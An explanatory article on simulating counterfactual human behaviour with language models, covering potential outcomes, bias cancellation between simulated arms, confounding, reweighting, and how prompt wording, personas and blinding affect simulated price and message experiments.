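# Simulating how people would have behaved under a different intervention with language models, and how far to trust the results

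## What it means to simulate what people would have done

A simulated counterfactual is a language model's prediction of how people would have behaved if they had received a different message, faced a different price or rule, or used a different version of a product. Researchers have long answered such questions by running experiments on people, but experiments take time and money, and some would be unethical or impossible. In the past few years, social scientists, companies and AI developers have therefore begun asking large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They describe a person and a situation in text and ask the model what that person would do.

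### A text message and two outcomes

In *A randomized controlled trial of an app-based intervention on physical activity*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) recruited 200 overweight people with type 2 diabetes at a hospital in Seoul and gave all of them a phone app that recorded their steps. To encourage them to walk more, 134 of the participants also received a weekly text for twelve weeks with a step target slightly above their previous average. Someone who had averaged 9,000 steps would be told, "Next week, aim to walk more than 10,000 steps a day!"

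The texts are the *intervention* (often called the "treatment"), which is what the researchers deliberately changed for some people. Each condition of the experiment is an *arm*. The control arm had the app alone and the treated arm had the app plus the texts, so the trial measured the effect of adding texts to the app. Texts may have a different effect on people without the app.

By week 12 the treated arm was walking 200 fewer steps a day than at the start, and the control arm was walking 766 fewer. If the treated arm would have declined as much as the control arm without the texts, then the texts prevented a loss of 566 steps a day, even though the treated arm's decline on its own looks like the result of a failed or even harmful intervention. People's *counterfactual* is what they would have done in the other arm, and the size of the effect depends on it.

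Statisticians write this with two *potential outcomes* for each person. Y(1) is the person's daily step count with the texts and Y(0) is the same person's step count without them. The effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). The *average treatment effect* (ATE) is the mean of these differences over everyone, which equals the difference between two means:

ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

We observe only one of the two numbers for each participant, Y(1) for those who got texts and Y(0) for the rest. Hernán and Robins (2024) point out in *Causal Inference* that the numbers are well defined only if "the texts" means one specific thing and one person's steps don't depend on whether anyone else got the texts.

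Randomization makes the second form of the equation usable. Chance alone decided who got the texts, regardless of fitness or motivation, and the arms started with similar step counts, 7,047 and 7,153. The control arm's mean can therefore be used to estimate what everyone would have done without texts, and the treated arm's mean to estimate what everyone would have done with them. If people had signed up for the texts themselves, keen walkers might have been more likely to do so, and the difference between the arms would have mixed their keenness with the effect of the texts.

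Even a good trial gives only an estimate. Individual changes varied by thousands of steps, so a gap of 566 steps a day could easily be chance (P = 0.365). The spreads that Kim and colleagues report imply a 95% confidence interval from about 660 fewer steps a day to about 1,790 more. A simulation that predicted no effect and one that predicted 1,000 extra steps would both be consistent with this trial.

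### This person, or people like this

Nobody can observe both potential outcomes on the same unit. In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, Holland (1986) called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. He argues that flicking a light switch on and off shows both outcomes only if we assume the light would have behaved the same way a moment earlier. That assumption is much less safe with people, because yesterday's message may still be affecting them, or they may have grown tired of it.

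The VALENTINE trial came about as close as a design can to observing the same person with and without an intervention. *Characteristics of Tailored Text Messages Associated With Increased Physical Activity* (Atluri, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes how the trial randomized 108 heart patients four times a day for six months to receive an exercise text or none, for a total of 70,552 randomizations. At any given moment, though, each patient either received a text or didn't, so the researchers still had to average. They report that among Fitbit wearers in the first month, a text raised the step count of the following hour by 17%.

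An average effect of zero can hide large effects on individuals. Hernán and Robins invent a family of 20 Greek gods and mortals and list whether each would die with and without a heart transplant. Ten would die if everyone had the transplant, and ten would die if no one did, so the ATE is zero. But the transplant changes the outcome for twelve of them, killing six and saving six. If one simulation predicted that the transplant made no difference to anybody, and another predicted all twelve changes correctly, both would score equally well against the average effect from a randomized trial of the family. Experiments can therefore test simulated averages, for a whole population or for subgroups of reasonable size, but not a model's prediction of what one named person would have done.

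"What would this person have done?" and "What would people like this do on average?" need separate answers. The blog *Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice* calls the first quantity the individual causal effect and the second the conditional average causal effect, which is the mean effect among people who share certain known characteristics. The Seoul trial provides an example of the second. In an unplanned subgroup analysis of the 114 participants who started below 7,500 steps, the text arm gained 1,319 steps and the control arm lost 139, a difference of 1,458. A woman who started at 5,000 steps belongs to that group, but the texts may still have had no effect on her or made her walk less.

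Simulations with language models usually address the second question, even when the prompt is worded like the first. The prompt contains a *persona*, a description of a person by age, sex, views or history. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) note in *The Illusion of Intervention* that a short persona, such as a 30-year-old man, defines a distribution over users rather than a single user. Even a perfect model could only answer for such men in general. Madden (2025) adds in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* that real models do not draw from that population either. They imitate what such a man might say, based on traces in their training text, and only human data can show whether the imitations average out to the real men's behaviour.

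### How a simulated experiment runs

To simulate the walking trial with a language model, a researcher first writes personas that match the makeup of the target population, such as its shares of women, people in their sixties and people who barely walk. A language model prompted with one of these personas is a *simulated participant*. The researcher then adds the text for one arm of the trial to the prompt. Both the control and treated prompts mention the app, but only the treated prompt quotes the message. Neither usually refers to the other arm, just as human participants usually see only their own condition. Finally, the researcher asks the model for an outcome, which may be a number of steps, a rating, a choice from a list or a whole conversation.

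Because models generate text with some randomness, the researcher repeats each prompt. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, whether a shopper would buy each of 40 grocery products at each of 11 prices. They drew 50 answers per combination, or 22,000 in all. Finally, the researcher averages the answers within each arm and subtracts one average from the other.

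simulated ATE = mean simulated outcome with the text − mean simulated outcome without it

More repetition pins down what the model answers on average. It brings that average no closer to what people do.

Unlike in a human trial, the same persona can go through both arms of a simulation, which removes the noise that comes from having different people in each. The output looks like the pair of outcomes that Holland said we cannot observe, but both are predictions. The intervention text can also alter unstated traits of the simulated person, a problem that Lin and colleagues call *user drift*. The simulated intervention is also simpler than the real one. Kim's participants got twelve texts over twelve weeks, in between work, bad weather and sore feet, whereas a simulated participant produces a number from a description of all that.

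### Forecasts, simulated participants and digital twins

Researchers use the word "predict" for procedures that work quite differently. The most direct is to ask the model for a *forecast* by describing an experiment and asking people in which arm will walk more, and by how much. This involves no simulated people, and the model can draw on whatever its training text contains about similar experiments. *The AI interviewer* reports that Chen and colleagues asked language models to forecast the results of 276 field experiments in economics, and it treats this work separately from studies with virtual participants.

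In the procedure from the previous section, the researcher asks the model to respond as the participants would, not to estimate the effect. Ashokkumar and colleagues used this procedure in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, despite the word "predict" in the title. They collected 70 survey experiments with 119,330 American participants, had GPT-4 simulate how a representative sample would respond to each condition, and inferred 469 effects by comparing the simulated responses across conditions.

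A *digital twin* is a simulated participant built from extensive data about one real person. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) say this data usually consists of earlier survey answers, interview transcripts and other personal information. According to *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*, Park and colleagues built a well-known set of twins from two-hour interviews with 1,052 people. The twins reproduced the participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

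That figure comes closer to a person-by-person check than anything a short persona allows, but it covers only questions that people answered. When a twin predicts how the person it models would have reacted to a message that person never received, there is no real answer to compare the prediction with. The extra data only narrow the group of "people like this", possibly by a lot.

### Who runs such simulations

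Simulation is most clearly appealing when there are many interventions to choose from. *A Crowdsourced Megastudy of 12 Digital Single-Session Interventions for Depression* summarizes a trial with a fitness chain that randomly assigned 61,293 gym members to one of 53 programmes to find out which would bring them back to the gym. Few organisations can run a trial that large. A model can work through 53 descriptions for the price of the computing, and the researcher can then test the best few on people. Hullman and colleagues call this *simulate-then-validate*, in contrast to *validate-then-simulate*, in which researchers show that a model matches people in one setting and then rely on it in a related setting where they have no human data. Ashokkumar and colleagues tried using simulation for pilot testing and for selecting interventions, and *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can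 estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) lists pretesting policy messages as an emerging application.

Companies ask how people would respond to different prices, framings and new products. Gui and Toubia name about a dozen firms that sell customer insights from language models, including Synthetic Users, Evidenza and the polling company Ipsos.

AI developers can use simulated users to test a new version of an assistant before releasing it to real ones. Lin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, give the example of two health coaches, one that discusses exercise in technical terms and another that keeps to generalities. Simulated users talk to both and report how satisfied they are.

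Some simulators use a language model but assume the intervention's effect instead of estimating it. In the physical-activity simulator from *Enhancing Adaptive Behavioral Interventions with LLM Inference from Participant-Described States* (2025), a language model writes the participants' reports of how they feel, but the designers' formula sets how many steps a message adds.

### A whole experiment, or one missing arm

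Most of these examples simulate the whole experiment. The model generates the outcomes in both arms, so the researcher needs no human outcome data, only a description of the population and the text of each condition.

The other use starts from real people whose behaviour in one arm has been recorded. Suppose the hospital in Seoul has step counts for 5,000 patients who never got a text. Their Y(0) is known and only Y(1) is missing. The researcher gives the model each patient's profile, perhaps with the recorded steps, adds the message, and asks how many steps the patient would have taken after receiving it. The estimated effect is the mean of the simulated outcomes minus the mean of the recorded ones.

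Li and Ji come close to this situation in a study of climate messages with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. They based each simulated response on a real participant's profile and chose between prompts only by how well the simulated answers fitted those of 5,093 people in the control group. Someone applying the method in practice would have to choose prompts the same way, because nobody would have received the intervention yet. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) studies a more cautious approach, which keeps real participants in the experiment and uses the model's predictions to make the estimate more precise.

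Filling in a missing arm is not necessarily the safer of the two uses, even though half of the comparison is real. The estimated effect is the difference between a human result and a simulated one, so it includes any general tendency of the model to make people walk too much or too little.

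## Which groups are compared, and which errors cancel

In an invented example, a health insurer's members exercise on 3.0 days a week on average, and the insurer is considering sending them a message encouraging more exercise. If everyone received the message, the average would rise to 3.5 days, so the true effect is 0.5 days. The insurer doesn't know this effect, so it asks a language model to simulate its members. The simulated participants average 3.8 days without the message and 4.5 with it.

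Subtracting one simulated arm from the other gives an effect of 4.5 − 3.8 = 0.7 days, which is roughly right. Subtracting the members' recorded average from the simulated treated arm uses real data but gives a worse estimate, 4.5 − 3.0 = 1.5 days, which is three times the true effect.

### The parts of a simulated outcome

Perkowski's *When Can We Trust Experiments on Digital Twins?* (2025) explains the difference with a model that Hullman and colleagues set out in their appendix. A real person's outcome is a sum of three parts:

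Y_i(a) = θ_i + aτ + ε_i(a)

Here a is 1 if person i receives the intervention and 0 if not. The stable personal part, θ_i, is how much this person exercises without the intervention. The effect, τ, is the same for everyone in the basic model. The last term is random variation, caused by things like a week of rain, that averages to zero.

The simulated outcome is the real one plus three errors:

Ŷ_i(a) = Y_i(a) + η_i + β_a + ξ_i(a)

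The personal bias, η_i, is the same in both arms. If the model portrays a retired teacher as a keener hiker than she is, it does so with or without the message. The arm-specific bias, β_a, arises from the text of one arm, for instance through the user drift that Lin and colleagues found. The last term is noise from the model's random text generation.

Subtracting the same person's two simulated outcomes removes everything that appears in both, including θ_i and η_i. Averaging over many simulated participants removes the noise. What remains is

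simulated ATE = τ + (β_1 − β_0)

The simulated ATE is correct if β_1 = β_0, which Perkowski calls the Treatment-Invariant Simulation Assumption. The model can exaggerate people's exercise by any amount, as long as the message doesn't change that amount. The *level bias* is the error within one arm. In the insurer's case, it is 0.8 days in the control arm and 1.0 in the treated arm. Nobody can tell from these totals how much of each is personal bias, but the 0.2-day difference between them doesn't cancel.

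A small average error does not guarantee a small error in the estimated effect. Hullman and colleagues describe a model that slightly overestimates one group's outcomes and underestimates another's by the same amount. If a model overestimates exercise by 0.1 days with the message and underestimates it by 0.1 days without it, its average error is zero, but its estimate of the effect is 0.2 days too high. If the effect varies between people, the errors must also average to zero among people with the same characteristics, or the estimated effects for those groups will be wrong.

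Personal and arm-specific bias may also multiply instead of adding up:

Ŷ_i(a) = Y_i(a) + η_i β_a + ξ_i(a)

The error in the simulated ATE is then E[η_i(β_1 − β_0)], and Perkowski's Interaction-Invariant Simulation Assumption requires this average to be zero. Suppose the message doubles any personal bias, so that β_0 = 1 and β_1 = 2. If the model simulates half the members as 0.4 days too active without the message and the other half as 0.4 days too inactive, it overstates the effect by 0.4 days in the first half and understates it by 0.4 days in the second. These errors cancel, so the ATE is correct. If it simulates everyone as 0.4 days too active without the message, the ATE is 0.4 days too large.

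With a single β for each arm, equal arm biases are still sufficient in this version because the product is zero for everybody, although Hullman and colleagues write that they no longer are. The extra condition matters if the arm biases vary from person to person and are equal only on average, since the differences between them may then be correlated with the personal biases.

Limits on the scale can also prevent cancellation. A week has seven days, so if the simulated members already exercised on 6.8 days without the message, the simulated effect could not exceed 0.2 days.

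### Real outcomes in one arm only

When the insurer compares simulated members who got the message with real members who didn't, the personal bias has nothing to cancel against:

mixed estimate = τ + E[η_i] + β_1

The estimate includes the treated arm's full level bias of 1.0 days. It would also be wrong if the insurer had sent everyone the message and simulated only the control arm. The insurer would then have calculated 3.5 − 3.8 = −0.3 days and concluded that the message made people exercise less.

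Medical researchers face the same problem in trials that give every patient the drug and use a model to predict how they would have done without it. These are usually clinical prediction models rather than language models, but the arithmetic is the same. Jingyuan Yang (2026) shows in *Digital Twins for Clinical Development* that the error in the estimated effect equals the average gap between the modelled and the true control outcomes of the treated patients. This gap may be large even if the model predicted past patients' outcomes well, because standard care or the way outcomes are measured may have changed since then. Researchers cannot tell from the data how large the gap is unless the same trial has a control arm.

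*Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (2025) describes a successful use of AI-generated controls. Researchers took a randomized leukaemia trial, discarded its placebo arm and matched the 134 patients on the drug sorafenib with generated controls. In their reanalysis of the real trial, the drug cut the rate of adverse events such as relapse to 0.64 times the rate on placebo. With the generated controls, the figure was 0.66. The researchers could check this estimate only because the trial had a real placebo arm.

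*Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (Zonghao Yang, 2026) compares real outcomes with simulated ones for almost 800,000 loans from the online lender LendingClub. Yang asked GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, what would have happened under a different set of interest rates that were 0.2 percentage points lower on average. In reality, 12.34% of the loans defaulted, compared with 9.65% in the simulation. If this difference were the effect of the new rates, they would have prevented about a fifth of all defaults.

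Level bias could easily account for a difference of that size. When Yang gave the model loans at their actual interest rates without revealing the outcomes, it predicted that 36.3% would default, but 12.3% did. The counterfactual prompts included each loan's recorded outcome, which should keep the answers closer to reality but causes other errors. Yang reasoned that a borrower who defaulted would also have defaulted at a higher interest rate, and that one who repaid would also have repaid at a lower rate. The model's answers contradicted this in about 15% of cases for defaulters and only 0.4% for repayers. Errors like these lower the simulated default rate even if the new interest rates make no difference.

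### Adding the simulated difference to the real average

The insurer can use its records without taking on the whole level bias. It adds the simulated difference to the recorded average of the members who didn't get the message:

predicted average with the message = 3.0 + (4.5 − 3.8) = 3.7 days

The true figure is 3.5. The estimated effect is still 0.7 days, as in the all-simulated comparison, so the records don't improve it. They do give the insurer a more realistic forecast of how much its members will exercise, since the simulation alone predicted 4.5 days.

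In effect, the insurer uses the records to measure a level bias of 0.8 days in the simulated control arm, then subtracts the same 0.8 from the simulated treated arm. This is more accurate than the mixed estimate whenever the treated arm's bias has the same sign and is more than half as large, here above 0.4 days. If the model got the treated arm right and only the control arm wrong, the mixed estimate would be better, but the insurer cannot tell from control data which is the case. Adjusting the prompt until the simulated control arm averages 3.0 days does not help, because the mixed and all-simulated estimates then agree and both contain the treated arm's full level bias.

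The repair also assumes that the bias is a fixed number of days. If the model instead inflates every average by the same percentage, the insurer should multiply, which gives 3.0 × 4.5 / 3.8 = 3.55 days, an effect of 0.55 days. This happens to be closer to the truth in the invented example, but the control averages fit "0.8 days too many" and "27% too many" equally well. Only data from people who received the intervention can show which is right. When the outcome is a series of weekly averages, the same repair and assumption apply to each week.

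### How much cancelled in two vaccination trials

In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026), Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues simulated two randomized trials of efforts to promote COVID-19 vaccination, one in Sweden and one in rural Ghana. For Sweden, GPT-4o's vaccination rates for each arm were off by 10 to 16 percentage points, but the root mean square error of its estimated effects was only 2.9 points, because most of the error in the rates cancelled when simulated arms were compared with each other. Comparing a simulated arm with a real one would have given an error of 10 points or more, over twice the trial's largest effect of 4.7 points.

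Even so, GPT-4o did worse than the *zero reference*, which predicts that no intervention has any effect and was off by 2.3 points. When true effects are this small, a little leftover bias is enough to make a simulation useless. In Ghana, GPT-4o's predicted rates were off by 47 to 72 points and its predicted effects by 14.0, compared with 10.2 for the zero reference. It predicted that cash payments would lower vaccination by 4 to 6 points, but in the trial they raised it by 11 to 13. The Ghanaian trial is a weak test, though, because the human results are so noisy that a forecaster who knew the true effects could have been off by as much as 14.3 points.

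Errors can also cancel for one intervention but not another. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, predicted an effect of 5.7 points for a payment in Sweden, close to the actual 4.7. For a task about arguments for vaccination, it predicted 43.1 points, but the actual effect was 0.5. Another small model, OLMo 2 7B, matched the zero reference in Sweden, but only because it predicted a vaccination rate of about 2% in every arm. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their errors are a poor guide to how large current models' errors are.

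### One population for both arms

Batistoni and colleagues simulated each participant only in the arm they had actually been in. Personal biases still cancelled on average because the trials were randomized. Without randomization, the same procedure can give badly wrong results.

Suppose the insurer has already sent its message to half of its members, and mostly to active ones. The simulation gives these invented results:

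| Members | Share of recipients | Share of non-recipients | Share of all members | Simulated days without message | Simulated days with message | Simulated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 80% | 20% | 50% | 5.0 | 5.3 | 0.3 |
| Inactive | 20% | 80% | 50% | 2.6 | 3.7 | 1.1 |

If the insurer simulates the recipients with the message and the non-recipients without it, the arms average 4.98 and 3.08 days. The difference of 1.9 days is larger than the effect in either group, because most of it is the difference between active and inactive people.

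To avoid this, the insurer must choose one target population and run all of that population's personas through both arms. The simulated difference is 4.5 − 3.8 = 0.7 days for all members, 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1.1 = 0.46 days for the recipients alone, and 0.94 days for the non-recipients. The recipients' figure helps the insurer decide whether the message was worth sending, and the non-recipients' figure helps it decide whether to send the message to everyone else. If the insurer wants to add a simulated difference to the non-recipients' recorded average, it should add 0.94 days, not 0.7.

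*What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) uses this design with real survey participants. In one of its two human studies, a message told American participants that 79% of the country's population believes Americans should try to fight global warming. The simulation builds a persona from the answers each participant gave before the message and runs each persona through both arms.

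If the insurer has already simulated the wrong mix of people, it can reweight them. Each person's weight is their group's share of the target population divided by its share of the sample. Active recipients get 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and inactive recipients get 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5, which lowers the treated average from 4.98 to 4.5 days. The weights are reversed for non-recipients, which raises the control average from 3.08 to 3.8 days.

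Reweighting also works on recorded outcomes, but it makes the average less precise. With these weights, the average for 1,000 real recipients is about as precise as an unweighted average for 640.

With many traits, some combinations will contain hardly anyone. Matching-adjusted indirect comparison, which Jingyuan Yang describes, gives person i with traits X_i the weight exp(α·X_i) and chooses α so that the weighted trait averages equal the target population's. It needs only published averages for the target, but two populations can have the same average age and share of women and still differ in how old the women are.

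All such weighting relies on two conditions that *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2026) states. First, people with the same measured traits must have the same distribution of outcomes in the sample and the target. Second, every kind of person in the target must have a chance of appearing in the sample, because weighting cannot make up for a group that is missing from it.

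The target data must also include the traits that the effect depends on. *Weight a Minute* (2025) tests weighting on artificial patients, and in one scenario the effect depends only on whether a patient has high blood pressure. One of its target populations is the general American population, for which the census data contain only demographic traits. Researchers could match age, sex and race perfectly and still have the wrong share of people with high blood pressure.

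### Differences that nobody recorded

Suppose the insurer sent its message to members who had asked for help getting fit, but nobody recorded who had asked. Suppose also that, within each activity group, recipients would have exercised 0.4 days more than non-recipients even without the message. After reweighting by activity, the recorded outcomes would still overstate the message's effect by 0.4 days, so a perfect simulation would appear to underestimate it by the same amount.

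Comparing two simulated arms avoids this error because both use the same personas. But the personas still leave out the request for help, so if the message works better on people who asked for help, the simulation may not show it.

*Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2023) proves that researchers cannot certify a simulator's predictions about interventions from records alone, even unlimited ones, without adding assumptions. One such assumption is that no unrecorded difference between people affects both who receives the intervention and how they respond. In a talk on this work, Cornish gave the example of a drug that causes weight gain only in people with a certain enzyme, and that only those people receive. Everyone in the records who takes the drug gains weight. A correct simulation of giving it to the whole population would show a smaller average gain,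 so it would seem wrong when compared with the records. Randomizing who gets the drug would solve the problem.

Records can still prove a simulator wrong. Suppose the half of the insurer's members who received the message averaged 4.0 days. If the other half had also received it, their average would have been between 0 and 7 days, so the average for all members would have been between 2.0 and 5.5. The records therefore rule out a simulated average of 6 days with the message, but they are consistent with both the simulated 4.5 and the true 3.5. Cornish and colleagues build a statistical test on bounds of this kind.

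## How changing the treatment changes the person the model imagines

Running the same personas through both arms holds their stated traits constant, but not the details the personas leave out. A persona may give a shopper's age and income but not what she paid last time or what the shop next door charges, and her simulated decision may depend on what the model assumes about both. If the intervention text changes those assumptions, the biases in the two arms no longer cancel.

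Gui and Toubia trace this problem to *blinding*, a practice that researchers carried over from human experiments. In those experiments, each participant usually sees one price or message and doesn't learn that others see different ones. This protects against experimenter demand effects, which *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* defines as distortions caused by participants trying to please the experimenter by confirming the hypothesis. The price in a survey can't change a human shopper's past, but a model makes up a simulated shopper's past from text that includes the price, so a different price can lead to a different past.

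### A price that someone set and a price that happened to occur

Suppose a shop sells a pack of cola for either 6 or 10 dollars. Half of its weeks are holiday weeks, when more people want cola. The owner knows this and charges 10 dollars in 90% of holiday weeks but only 10% of ordinary weeks.

| Share of shoppers who buy | At 6 dollars | At 10 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| In a holiday week | 80% | 65% |
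| In an ordinary week | 40% | 25% |
| In the shop's records | 44% | 61% |
| If a coin toss sets the price each week | 60% | 45% |

Raising the price from 6 to 10 dollars drives away 15 of every 100 shoppers in both holiday and ordinary weeks. But in the records, more people buy at 10 dollars than at 6, because most of the expensive weeks are holiday weeks, when more people buy.

Statisticians write the figures from the records as P(Y | D), the probability of a purchase Y when the price happens to be D. They write the coin-toss figures as P(Y | do(D)), the probability of a purchase when someone sets the price to D regardless of the circumstances. The first, observational figure is the right one for guessing from the price tag whether a shopper bought cola, but an owner considering a price rise needs the second, interventional one.

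Gui and Toubia express the gap with a simple equation, Y = βD + U, in which β is the effect of the price and U is everything else that affects the purchase. Someone who fits a straight line to the records gets

observed slope = β + Cov(U, D) / Var(D)

In the invented shop, β is −3.75 percentage points per dollar. The shop tends to charge more when demand is high, which adds 8 points, so the observed slope is +4.25. Setting the price at random makes the covariance zero, and the slope then equals β.

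Language models learn mainly from text about a world in which prices are set for reasons. If a prompt names a price without saying how it was set, Gui and Toubia think it plausible that the model will treat the price as an observation and answer accordingly. *Compared to What?* (2026) points out that even a one-word change to a prompt is a compound treatment, since it can change both the intended variable and how the model interprets the rest of the text.

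### Why no model can answer both questions

Gui and Toubia define a *prompting strategy* as a rule, s, that turns each question into a prompt. The strategy is *ambiguous* if two questions with different correct answers produce the same prompt. "The cola costs 10 dollars. Do you buy it?" is an ambiguous prompt if it stands for both of these questions:

- q₁, the interventional question: how many people buy when someone sets the price to 10 dollars? The correct answer, a₁, is 45%.
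- q₂, the observational question: how many people buy when the price happens to be 10 dollars? The correct answer, a₂, is 61%.

Let f be any model and f(p) its answer to prompt p. Both questions produce the same prompt, so s(q₁) = s(q₂) = p. If the model answers the interventional question correctly, then f(p) = a₁. But f(p) is also its answer to the observational question, where a₁ is wrong because a₁ ≠ a₂. The proof assumes nothing about how the model works, so the result also holds for larger or better trained models.

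The proof doesn't show that the researcher's question is the one the model will get wrong. A model that always interpreted such prompts as interventional would be right in every simulated price experiment, and would mislead only people asking about ordinary sales records. How models actually interpret these prompts has to be tested.

Adding detail can make a prompt more ambiguous. In one of Gui and Toubia's examples, a customer who has just read an article about sugar and health sees a pack of Coke with its sugar content, price and soda tax. The experimenter might have varied the price, the article or the sugar label, and each possibility is a different causal question.

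### Forty products at eleven prices

Gui and Toubia simulated grocery purchases with GPT-4o-mini, varying each product's price from zero to 200% of its regular price at Walmart. Before simulating any purchases, they gave the model a current price and asked it to fill in what the customer had paid last time, what a competing brand cost, or how many days remained before the product expired. All three rose with the current price. These are sensible guesses about real shops, where cheap food is often close to its expiry date, but in an experiment with random prices, all three quantities should be unrelated to the current price.

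Gui and Toubia then asked 1,000 Americans whether they would buy each of the 40 products at a randomly drawn price. The share of people willing to buy fell as the price rose. In the simulation, it first rose and then fell, even without the price of zero, which a model might misinterpret.

The imagined circumstances could explain this shape. Simulated shoppers may avoid food with a low price if the price suggests that the food is about to expire, and they may accept a high price if it suggests that competitors are expensive too. However, Gui and Toubia asked about these circumstances in separate prompts, so their results don't show that the same assumptions affected the purchases.

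In *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation*, Kong, Jin and Zhang (2026) repeated the simulation with the larger GPT-4o and asked it to reason in writing before answering. They got the inverted U again. In its reasoning, the model treated a price of zero as a probable mistake and declined to buy. Here too the model inferred the circumstances from the price, though Gui and Toubia did not measure this particular inference.

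Not every blind simulation produces an inverted U. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), the share of simulated shoppers choosing Pampers diapers fell as the price rose, except for upticks at 35 and 40 dollars. In the prompt, the shopper had come to the store to buy diapers, so the model didn't have to infer from the price whether the shopper wanted any.

### Describing the shopper and the shop in more detail

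Economists who analyse sales records deal with this kind of distortion by controlling for *covariates*, background variables such as income or season. The obvious equivalent in a simulation is to state these variables in the prompt. Gui and Toubia generated 500 personas per product, with details such as age, income, occupation and household size, and tested each persona at all 11 prices. The demand curve moved closer to the human one but still didn't match it.

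Next they fixed the price of a competing brand. In the Coca-Cola example, the prompt now said that a similar product cost 8.26 dollars, Coke's regular price. Simulated customers then bought Coke if it cost no more than the competitor and refused it otherwise, so the demand curve became a step. Real customers don't all check the competitor's price, and some simply prefer Coke.

Gui and Toubia attribute the step to *focalism*, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever a question mentions. Writing a competitor's price into a prompt changes the simulated customer's decision, whereas an economist controls for that price after real customers have decided.

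*What Makes a Sale?* (2026) simulated purchases with eight models, then removed the original price and the discount label from the prompt, leaving only the final price. The simulated buyers kept about 54% of their sensitivity to price. Real shoppers also respond to sale labels, so the lost 46% isn't all exaggeration by the models, but a researcher who mentions a discount only to make the scene realistic may change the result substantially.

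To see how much detail is best, Gui and Toubia used a second group of people, who had taken the same pricing survey and also answered many questions about themselves. The error is the average absolute gap between simulated and human purchase rates, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 14 demographic covariates, it was 0.225. Adding a score for how easily the person spends money reduced it to 0.097. Most further additions, such as risk aversion and financial literacy, increased the error, which was 0.203 with 25 covariates and 0.193 with 30.

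Gui and Toubia suggest that focalism may cause the rise. But they added the covariates in a single fixed order, so their results can't separate the effect of the number of covariates from the effect of their content. The fifteenth covariate, which helped so much, is directly about spending, and a different trait in that position might have had no effect. Lin and colleagues test for drift with negative control outcomes, which are traits that the intervention cannot change. They find that attributes relevant to the experiment reduce bias, while less relevant ones sometimes increase it.

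Stating a covariate doesn't always hold it fixed, either. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, changed a trait in the persona, such as the user's appetite for risk, and looked for changes in unrelated choices, such as whether the user would take a tangerine or a pewter phone case. Unrelated choices shifted in all 13 models they tested. They then tried to prevent this in five open models, counting a case as a failure if the choice shifted by more than 15 percentage points:

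- When the persona stated a definite preference, for instance for muted colours, at most 3.6% of cases failed.
- When the persona said that the user had no preference, between 38% and 76% failed, depending on the model.

Most people have no view on most things, so a realistic persona would often need to state that the person has no preference, which works badly. Stating a definite preference also caused a problem. In some models, simulated users who preferred muted colours also became less willing to take risks, which weakened the effect the researchers wanted to measure. In a simulated investment task, meaningless colour labels on the brochures changed the estimated effect of risk appetite by 25.5 percentage points, even though the models correctly reported that the user had no colour preference. Asking a simulated participant about a trait is therefore a poor test of whether the trait influenced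 the decision.

### Telling the model about the experiment

Gui and Toubia prefer to tell the model how the experiment works, which they call *unblinding*. In their blind prompt, they tell the model that it is a customer. In the unblinded prompt, they tell it that it is an expert in predicting customers' behaviour, that the survey draws the price at random between a stated minimum and maximum, and that the customer sees only one price and doesn't know about the draw. The interventional question now has its own prompt, so the proof no longer applies.

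This lowered the error in every GPT model they tried, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, by 1% to more than 60%. They also *fine-tuned* GPT-4o-mini (trained it further) on the human survey answers for three groups of products and tested it on a fourth, so the model had to predict demand for kinds of goods it hadn't been fine-tuned on. The table gives the errors for each combination of training and test prompts.

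| Training of GPT-4o-mini | Error with blind test prompt | Error with unblinded test prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.532 | 0.397 |
| Survey, blind prompts | 0.134 | 0.128 |
| Survey, unblinded prompts | 0.130 | 0.113 |
| Survey and Amazon data, blind prompts | 0.233 | 0.126 |
| Survey and Amazon data, unblinded prompts | 0.145 | 0.120 |

Without fine-tuning, unblinding cut the average error by a quarter, but the error was still 40 percentage points. The blind simulation was off by more than 50 points on average, which is the most anyone could be off by answering "50%" for every product and price.

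Fine-tuning helped much more, even with blind prompts. The prompts were still as ambiguous, but the model had evidently learned from training on survey answers which answer the researchers wanted. Unblinding both the training and test prompts reduced the error by a further 16%, from 0.134 to 0.113.

Gui and Toubia found stronger evidence for unblinding when they added 10,000 Amazon purchase records to the training data. The records include no cases of people deciding not to buy, so they provide no useful information about how price affects demand. Adding them raised the error from 0.134 to 0.233 when prompts were blind in both training and testing, but only from 0.113 to 0.120 when prompts were unblinded in both. The model trained on blind prompts also had a low error, 0.126, when the test prompt described the experiment. Its training data contained no such descriptions, so the description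 must have helped in some way other than by marking which examples came from the survey.

These figures measure errors in purchase rates, not in the effect of a price change. The shape of the demand curve is better evidence about the effect.

The results also don't show that unblinding can replace personas. A persona with 15 covariates had an error of 0.097, lower than any figure in the table. That figure came from a different group of people and different prompts, so it can't show which remedy works better, but it gives researchers little reason to choose only one.

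### Forecasting as an expert or answering as a participant

Real shoppers don't know that a researcher drew the price at random, so a simulated shopper who knows this is no longer in their position. Gui and Toubia's unblinded prompt avoids this problem by giving the model the role of an outside expert, but the model then forecasts what a customer would do instead of simulating the customer.

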